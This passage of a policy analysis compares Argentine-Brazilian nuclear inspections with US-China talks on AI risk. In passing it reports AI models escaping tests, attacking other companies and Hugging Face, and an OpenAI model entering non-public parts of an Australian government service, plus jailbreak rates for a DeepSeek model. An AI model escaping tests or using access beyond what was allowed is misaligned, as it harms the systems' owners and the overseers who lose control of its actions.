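Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. Brazilian officials realised at once that they would have to open their own plant in return, and the head of Brazil's nuclear commission advised Sarney not to go because he expected demands for even more openness. Sarney went anyway, with about 100 people. Two months later, before announcing publicly that Brazil too could now enrich uranium, he sent a personal envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín. Argentina had given Brazil similar notice in 1983.

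The presidents' visits were most useful as a sign that neither leader would let his own nuclear officials use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. A president touring a plant can't tell whether anyone is diverting uranium. Technicians from the two countries had begun visiting each other's sites earlier and understood more of what they saw, though their hosts kept some industrial secrets.

### How each country inspects the other

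In November 1990 the next presidents, Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. Experts had met five or six times that year to design it. One of them recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC* that they had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly. Instead, the two governments created a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in July 1991. They also promised not to test, make or possess nuclear weapons, and gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which both had wanted to keep as an option for work such as digging canals.

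Inspectors start from the plant's own accounts. Suppose a fuel factory begins the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 left. If inspectors find only 540, the operator has to explain the missing 10 kilograms. Some may be stuck in pipes, and no measurement is exact, so inspectors must judge whether the gap is too large for such causes to explain. Between visits, cameras and metal seals help show whether anyone has moved material or opened a container.

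ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, which it says keeps the results impartial. The inspectors collect their equipment and seals from ABACC, visit the plant with its operator, then write a report and update a shared database. So each country learns about the other's plants from its own citizens, who have no national reason to hide a violation. They work alongside IAEA inspectors, which also reassures other governments that the two countries aren't covering for each other.

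The agency lists 77 facilities under safeguards, 51 in Argentina and 26 in Brazil. According to Dias (2024), how often inspectors visit each one depends on factors such as the type and amount of material, how easy it is to reach and how long it would take to convert. In 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentine facilities and Argentines made 60 to Brazilian ones, the news agency IPS reported. This kind of accounting works best at plants that governments have declared, and a secret plant with its own undeclared supply of uranium would be much harder to detect.

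### Why did they cooperate?

The river settlement best explains when cooperation began. Geisel had made it a condition of cooperation, and the first nuclear agreement came seven months later. Argentina also had good reason to want a peaceful northern border, since it had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978. But the settlement can't explain why the two countries accepted inspections more than a decade later.

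The process began before civilian rule, since two military presidents signed the 1980 agreement, but civilian rule mattered more for the later steps. Argentina's generals had shown interest in mutual inspections in 1977, but Alfonsín was the first to make a definite proposal. Closer ties with Brazil also helped him keep his armed forces in check, and they had lost a war and were too weak to resist. Sarney depended more on his generals, which is one reason Brazil moved more slowly.

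Debt and inflation made nuclear ambitions harder to afford. Finance officials in both countries also worried that foreign suspicion would deter investors. But a poor government can cut its nuclear budget without opening its facilities to its neighbour. The lack of money also harmed cooperation. A plan to develop an advanced reactor together failed, and delegations began meeting in border towns because they couldn't pay for international travel.

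Argentina and Brazil both resented outside pressure, which gave them a reason to work together. In 1978 the United States passed a law that cut off nuclear exports to countries that refused full international safeguards. Argentine and Brazilian diplomats opposed such rules together, and by the early 1990s they took turns speaking for both countries at the IAEA. Ornstein said that an agreement with Brazil was the only way to reassure the world without accepting full IAEA safeguards. The two countries' inspections of each other were therefore meant to reassure the United States at least as much as to reassure each other.

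American policy both hindered and helped cooperation between the two countries. According to Ornstein, Argentina secretly built Pilcaniyeu, one of the plants that alarmed foreigners, because the Carter administration had refused to supply enriched uranium. But an American congressman, Paul Findley, suggested mutual inspections to both governments in 1977, and American officials later encouraged the idea and helped train inspectors.

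Several causes together led Argentina and Brazil to stop treating each other's nuclear programmes as a threat. The river settlement made talks possible, outside pressure gave the two countries a reason to hold them, and the civilian presidents used them to arrange access to each other's secret plants. Debt probably made it easier to give up options that neither country could afford to use.

### Which came first, the words or the inspections?

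Alfonsín and Sarney declared their peaceful intentions in 1985, nearly six years before their successors created ABACC. Mallea and colleagues conclude that trust between leaders, diplomats and scientists made the inspections possible, and that the inspections then protected the arrangement against future leaders who might want to abandon it. The Cachimbo affair supports the idea that trust came first. If Argentina had needed inspections before it could believe Brazil, the report of test shafts should have ended the talks, but they continued.

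But the participants knew that Wheeler had set up the project to study trust, so they may have overstated its importance. Argentina could also risk believing Brazil in 1986 because it saw no sign that Brazil was close to building a bomb. If Brazil's programme had been more advanced, the same assurances might have had little effect.

Before the two countries adopted this language, they had settled the river dispute, and their scientists had known each other for years. Opening a secret plant was also more convincing than a declaration, because a government building a bomb there would not want visitors. The two countries moved from a practical settlement to promises, then visits, then regular inspections, and each step made the next easier to defend at home.

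The two countries' promises had more to do with defending a shared right to technology than with a shared danger. In the 1985 declaration, the presidents spoke of the benefits of nuclear energy and the growing difficulty of buying equipment abroad. The case is good evidence that rivals can reassure each other, but weak evidence that appeals to shared risk persuade them to try.

### Differences from the United States and China

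Argentina and Brazil were regional powers that depended on richer countries for fuel, equipment and credit. No outside government has similar leverage over both the United States and China. The United States itself imposes the main restrictions on Chinese AI, so resentment of foreign restrictions, which united Argentina and Brazil, divides the United States and China.

Neither Argentina nor Brazil had deployed nuclear weapons, so they only had to give up the option of deploying them. American and Chinese companies, by contrast, already sell AI to millions of customers, and both countries' armed forces want it. Limits on AI are also harder to verify because AI models can be copied, whereas inspectors in South America could visit a known set of plants and weigh the nuclear material inside.

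The two nuclear programmes were also roughly equal by the time inspections began. Ricupero said that Brazil's enrichment success in 1987 was "as if we had tied the game", because Brazilian officials who had resisted an agreement no longer feared being stuck in second place. The United States still leads in AI, so an agreement that froze the present gap would be much harder for China to accept than for the United States.

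## What have Washington and Beijing said and agreed about shared AI risk?

The United States and China have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI risks and to set up an incident channel for warning each other when something goes badly wrong. As of 5 December 2026, neither government has published rules for using the channel, and there is no public confirmation that the talks planned for November took place. American officials speak of shared risks more than they did a year ago, but they still describe AI as a race.

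### Agreements under Biden

At an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose, and that governments could best deal with many of the risks together. This is close to the shared-risk frame, but the declaration did not require any specific action. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which included the United States but not China, agreed to work with companies on testing new models before release.

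Two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said the Chinese delegation had complained about American restrictions. No second round followed. The two governments supported each other's United Nations resolutions on AI that year, an American one on safe systems and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology.

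Their most specific promise came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and they didn't agree on a way to check it.

Trump returned to office two months later. In February 2025, his administration declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed.

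### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Date and place | Outcome | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May, Beijing | Agreement to start government talks on AI | Public remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman |
| 20 September, New York | First talks | Chinese state media and Bessent's remarks to reporters |
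| 23–25 September, Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Written statements by both governments |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | More cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control | The Chinese written account |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Humans to take part in military decisions | Bessent's remarks |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks |

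During the Beijing visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He expected a "protocol" mainly intended to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan for talks on 19 May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The White House seems to have given AI less prominence. Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* summarises the American statement in enough detail to include export approvals for beef plants, but lists nothing on AI.

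Bessent held the first talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in trade negotiations, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that contacts on AI would continue, to prevent threats from the most advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Prensa estatal china califica de "constructivas" las negociaciones comerciales con EE.UU* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, so it evidently did not count Geneva.

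Xi arrived in Washington three days later. By the end of his visit, the two governments had agreed on the regular dialogue and the channel. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes ties between the countries. He expected the next talks to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and how people can stay in control of them. He was proposing to discuss with China a subject it had been outside of at Bletchley in 2023. He also said that Americans should have "no illusions" about the two countries' differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

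### Comparing the statements

The two written statements from September match on nearly everything except their name for the technology. The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese announcement |
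|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both countries supposedly agreed to adopt | "Artificial intelligence", with no mention of a new name |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

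Trump wanted the new name because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The agreement may be narrower than he suggests, since Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries would use the term for "applicable technologies", without listing them. Trump said in November that Xi likes the name, but Chinese officials were still calling the technology artificial intelligence.

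The difference will matter little if both sides have the same systems in mind. But an incident channel limited to superintelligence as the researchers define it would have nothing to report yet. The name also makes AI sound both more dangerous and more worth winning, and Trump drew both conclusions from it at a press conference on 20 November. He said the technology "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up guardrails, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He also said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

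The accounts of what the leaders told each other differ more. A few hours before the September meeting, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Chinese account of the meeting has Trump saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, points out that the White House had not published an account by the next morning. Each government therefore described the other as agreeing with it more than the other had said publicly. Trump may well have used those words in private, but the only evidence is the account from the Chinese government, which wanted him to say them.

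The same thing happened after Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, following that account, reported that Trump asked for wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. The White House had still not released its own account the next day, when Trump and Bessent began describing the results in spoken remarks.

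### The promise about military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first part covers all military decisions but the second covers only major actions, and nobody has said which the leaders meant.

VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that AI should remain under human control, and did not mention military systems. Its words are compatible with Bessent's, but Chinese officials had used them for years before Shenzhen.

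Even a clear promise would need more detail. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to software, or would have to confirm each strike. In the first case, a person could authorise a swarm of drones in the morning and the drones could choose their targets all day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has set limits beforehand. The Pentagon is also moving towards more autonomy. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

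The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered far less than the 2026 understanding, but both governments put it in writing, so an official in either country can still quote it. An American official who wanted to hold China to the 2026 understanding would have only a television interview to cite.

### The missing November round

Both governments had promised to hold another round of talks in November. Many people expected it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but Bessent and He do not appear to have held a separate meeting on AI there. In late November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and that officials were preparing the agenda online and in person. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, who has written about how the race weakens regulation, wrote in Caixin about what the two governments should discuss next. The article's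 photo caption still described the round as planned for that month.

If officials met on the 27th, neither government seems to have announced it. Early in December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism unclear. A delay seems somewhat more likely than a secret meeting. Both governments had publicised the September talks, and Bessent had advertised the next ones in a speech, so a successful round would probably have produced at least a short statement. But technical talks often get no publicity, so officials may have met quietly.

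Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Washington, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new agreement is more likely to come from the two presidents' own meeting than from the group.

### What the incident channel still lacks

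Bessent said the channel would let either government tell the other directly and quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash would count as serious.

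These details would matter in an accident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI would first have had to notice the break-in and tell the American government, but the two governments have published no deadline for that. Someone in Washington would then have had to decide whether a break-in with no known exposure of patient records was serious enough to report, and would have needed to know which office in Beijing to contact. Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe the message and whether to hold back any response while the Americans investigated. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that either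 government could currently convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. The article listed questions for the November round, including which model behaviours count as a severe loss of control, how quickly each side must report an incident, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two countries to align their definitions of an AI accident.

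The American proposal to cover incidents that threaten national security would set a high threshold, which would keep out trivial reports but could also exclude the early, harmless accidents from which both sides might learn most. The two governments may have settled some of these questions in private. If they have, they haven't published the rules for the companies that would have to notice and report an accident.

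### Did Bessent change frames?

Earlier in 2026, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but America set the world's standard. By November, he was proposing to compare testing methods with China. The dates don't support the conclusion that he changed his mind in between.

Bessent was already promising talks in May. On 8 September, less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng, Bessent told an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart News that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He also said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Yeni Safak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China* reported that he then told a House committee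 it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had AI, and immediately afterwards called himself the person who manages the relationship with China on AI.

His language depended more on his audience than on the date. He warned of defeat when speaking to American conservatives and lawmakers, partly to defend unpopular data centres, and talked about shared risks to a group that wants better relations with China. He may have meant what he said each time, but the November speech is weak evidence that his beliefs changed.

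His proposed remedies are a better guide. Exchanging testing methods and warning each other of accidents belong to the shared-risk frame, because they would help even if neither country gained on the other. Ten days after the speech, CNBC asked how America could cooperate on military AI and still win. Bessent answered that these were "two very different" matters, and that America "must stay ahead" in the race. He then blamed Chinese models for attacks that use AI and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which is a race-frame remedy for a danger both countries face.

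His account of the danger also left out the accidents that had put AI safety on the agenda that summer, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped from tests and attacked other companies. American laboratories can't protect anyone from such accidents just by staying ahead, even though criminals may well prefer Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download.

Bessent therefore now describes a few subjects as shared risks and still describes everything else as a race. The governments agreed to talk in May and announced the channel in September, before Bessent gave his fullest public account of shared risk in November. This order suggests that his new language did little to cause the agreement and that he was explaining an existing policy. Such an explanation can still help keep a policy in place, because other officials can repeat it when critics accuse them of helping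 China.

### Trump, guardrails and "globalist" rules

Trump's words changed more sharply than Bessent's. In September he called fears about AI a hoax. He also told the United Nations that America "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI", as reported in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). On the day he met Xi, he wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Two months later he promised guardrails with Xi and told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

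He has not said what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two countries would negotiate them. He also ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", which could exclude almost any rule a large AI company dislikes.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Trump objects mainly to global institutions, and an arrangement between two presidents leaves him in control of what America accepts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, drew this distinction after the September summit. He wrote that America was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

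Beijing disagrees and wants the United Nations to lead. Yuyuan Tantian suggested using the November round to let more countries be heard. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree that a danger threatens them both and still argue about who else should join the talks.

China's official language has changed less because its leaders were already talking about human control and shared benefits. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". But Chinese AI leaders have not become more willing to slow down. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on the country's strategic advisory committee for AI, said that "development is paramount" and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. That exception covers much of what worries American safety researchers.

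### A chip rule three days before the meeting

On 16 November the American Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Before the rule, a Chinese developer that could not buy such chips could still train a model on them in a Malaysian data centre. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

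China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Yet the meeting went ahead, and the Chinese account did not mention chips. Both governments kept the subject separate from AI safety, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended in May to improve the atmosphere for talks.

The rule is the clearest evidence that American policy still treats AI as a race, despite the talk of shared risk. Officials went ahead with a measure meant to hold China back in the same week that they announced a common interest in safety. Bessent, who was in charge of the AI talks, was also among those pressing for tighter chip restrictions, and had been frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long over them. Trump did reportedly put off some tougher measures, and told reporters that nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there". This small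 concession to diplomacy concerned the timing of the visit rather than the dangers of AI.

A Chinese official could read the rule as proof that America wants safety talks only on terms that keep China behind. An American official could reply that Washington and Moscow kept a nuclear hotline open while both built more missiles. Neither government has yet given up anything of value for AI safety, so neither has given the other much reason to change its mind.

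### What brought them to the table

Fear of hacking was probably the main reason the talks started. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release. When Bessent announced the talks a month later, he spoke mainly about keeping such models from non-state actors. His job also gave him reason to worry, because the Treasury had been asking American banks about AI risks since March. Criminals who can break into banks threaten both countries' financial systems, so hacking is an easier subject for the talks than military AI or the race to AGI.

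Accidents with AI agents cannot explain the May decision, because the best-known ones happened or became public later. They are a much more plausible explanation for the September agreement. A channel for incidents could keep a government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, though it is of little use against a criminal gang.

Trade diplomacy explains the form of the talks. The same two men lead the negotiations on AI and on tariffs, and the first AI talks were part of a trade round. In September the governments extended the trade truce from 10 November to 10 January. Both presidents wanted their summits to produce something, and a dialogue with no binding commitments is easy to announce. The concern may still have been sincere, since governments often save announcements for summits. But because the AI talks are tied to trade, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt talks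 about accidents, as the Taiwan crisis interrupted climate talks in 2022.

Trump's confidence may also have helped. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that believing America is ahead gives Trump "more leeway" to approve talks, which would fit the earlier argument that a president who can claim to be winning can more easily ease off. Domestic pressure had also grown. Voters from both parties had objected to new data centres in the midterm elections, and a series of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, although officials said there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

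The personal relationship between Trump and Xi is the hardest influence to judge. Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and that Trump told him they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Such trust may explain why Trump will discuss guardrails with Xi but not with the United Nations. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing's warmth largely as a way to stop further export controls, and the departments whose secretaries sat beside Trump in Shenzhen had helped draft the latest ones.

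## What cooperation could last while competition continues?

While they compete, the United States and China could keep warning each other of accidents, acting against criminals and comparing some test methods, because each would gain from doing its part even if the other did little. Limits on military AI and a joint slowdown would require both to give up something valuable, and neither could yet be sure that the other had done so. The table lists the main proposals, starting with the one that needs the least trust.

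| Proposal | What both sides gain | What it could reveal | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | Security failures, and flaws that hackers could use | Compare warnings with accidents that later become public |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals | Fewer attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids | How each country guards its models and tracks criminals | Test any model whose weights are public |
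| Exchanging test methods | Better tests, and results that both can interpret | Techniques for improving or breaking into models | Each side tries the method on models it can run |
| Limits on military use | Less risk of a war that nobody chose | How weapons and command systems work | Hardly possible, except for behaviour others can see |
| A joint slowdown | More time to make AI safe | Where the chips are and what companies are building | Count chips and put inspectors inside companies |

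### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese. They read government rules, technical standards and company reports in the original languages, and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, then judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

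Chinese and American documents overlapped strongly on making AI reliable and telling users how it works, but only moderately on dangerous capabilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Documents from both countries mentioned chemical weapons, for example, but a Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were more interested in how much a model would help someone build a weapon. The documents overlapped little on controlling data and computing power, which most plans for a slowdown rely on.

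Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. Their readers settled disagreements by discussion, and the team did not measure how often the readers agreed. China's safety framework of September 2025 moved closer to American concerns by covering AI that helps with weapons and AI that copies itself beyond human control. The study is therefore a better guide to which subjects experts could discuss than to what either government would accept now.

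### Incident warnings and unanswered calls

A government that sends a warning usually benefits from it too. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan says the channel might cover, for example, an American model accidentally shutting down a Chinese hospital. If that happened, Washington would want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered an attack. In the same article, Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

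The warning might also reveal a software flaw before anyone has fixed it. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect such information. A first message could give the time, the systems affected and an assurance that the incident was unintended, but leave out how the model got in.

China has a poor record of answering American calls in a crisis. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after they landed there. In the first hours after the collision, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to answer the phone.

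The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Before the American–Soviet hotline, communicating in a crisis was partly a technical problem. Lawfare recounts that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had to send urgent telegrams by messenger and could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat. In 2001 and 2023 the telephones between Washington and Beijing worked, so better equipment would not have helped. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position. Beijing has also cut off contact to show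 anger, as it did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

The balloon is a closer precedent for an AI accident than the refused call is. Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, but is not known to have warned Washington before Americans spotted it. A government whose AI escaped might likewise say nothing and hope nobody noticed.

Routine contacts have done better. In November 2025, American and Chinese naval officers met in Hawaii to discuss actual encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The meeting, their second that year, went ahead even though the Chinese navy objected to American patrols. This suggests that technical staff should use the AI channel regularly for small incidents and be able to acknowledge a message without asking their leaders first. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting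 nuclear command systems should still reach both leaders quickly.

### Keeping dangerous models from criminals

Neither government loses a military advantage when the other stops a gang from attacking banks. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both American and Chinese documents stressed preventing the theft of model weights. The researchers recommended official talks on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors.

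Some cooperation needs no trust, because anyone can download an open model and test it. The Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) cites American government tests of a DeepSeek model released in 2025. Standard methods of getting round safeguards got it to give harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The American government had an interest in making Chinese models look unsafe, but Chinese researchers could check the results by repeating the tests.

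Testing a dangerous model after its release is too late to stop it from spreading. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that independent auditors test models before release for risks involving hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Washington could bar American websites from distributing foreign models that had not passed, whether or not Beijing agreed. Chinese companies might see this as a trade barrier, so MacCarthy wants a neutral standards body to write the tests. Finding one that both governments consider neutral would be hard.

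China has its own reasons to act. MacCarthy reports that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed because it fears attacks on Chinese networks. But each government also accuses the other's state hackers of such attacks, and an agreement about criminals would not restrain state hackers.

### How much to reveal about testing

The Foreign Affairs essay proposes that the two countries share how they run safety tests but keep the sensitive details secret. For example, to test whether a model helps people make a dangerous substance, researchers could ask one group to make a harmless substitute with the model's help and another to make it using only published literature, then compare the results. American and Chinese experts could discuss the size of the groups and the security of the laboratory without disclosing which questions got the model to help.

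Tests of hacking ability would be harder to share, because a developer can use a test that scores a model on finding software flaws to train the next model to score higher. The two governments could start by separately testing the same open model and comparing their results. This would show whether they understood the method the same way, without giving either access to the other's secret models.

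American critics could object that the United States would teach more than it learned, because it has more experience testing for catastrophic risks. The gap may be narrowing. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven types of severe risk. American companies use Chinese models, so better Chinese tests would protect Americans too.

### Track-two dialogues

Experts outside government have been preparing for such exchanges for years. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of a track-two dialogue since 2019, according to Yaqi Li in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The talks continued through the pandemic, the Taiwan crisis and two changes of American president. Li thinks funding from private foundations helped. The participants also wrote a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of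 AI terms, which could help officials agree on what counts as an accident.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. At the first meeting, in 2023, the scientists called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In Beijing the next year, they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

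Li says this work rarely reaches American officials because the researchers who attend the dialogues and the analysts who brief Congress on China have different funders and move in largely separate circles. There is no procedure for passing the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary to the American agency that writes technical standards. Chinese participants are closer to their government and can reach officials more easily, but Americans find them harder to trust because they may be repeating official views. Li recommends appointing go-betweens at both countries' standards bodies, hiring dialogue participants into government and briefing officials regularly.

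Expert dialogues may help prepare the way for government agreements even while the two countries compete. A Brookings article credits five years of its dialogue with Tsinghua with laying the groundwork for Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Brookings ran the dialogue and has reason to claim the credit, and the promise required little of either side. Still, its account fits the history of the Pugwash meetings, which had the most influence once a leader wanted their ideas. Earlier in 2026, Li doubted that the Trump administration would agree to any framework for cooperation on AI, but it agreed to one within months. If experts wait for political conditions to improve before preparing proposals, they may therefore have little time to do so.

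### Limits on military use

Neither country can check whether the other keeps people in charge of its weapons. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval. Inspectors would need to see the software and the orders, which neither military is likely to show a rival. The country that owns the drone could also alter its records after an attack.

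Neither government wants a machine to start a war, so each still has its own reason to keep the promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. That reason is weaker in battle, when waiting for a person to decide might mean losing.

Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to keep. For example, the two countries could agree on how close their uncrewed ships and aircraft may come to each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions between warships. Each side could see when the other broke such a rule without learning how the other's software worked.

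### The hardest case: a joint slowdown

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that more than 1,200 people soon signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

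Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) did ask, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned systems might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, but thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

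Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether the companies kept their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

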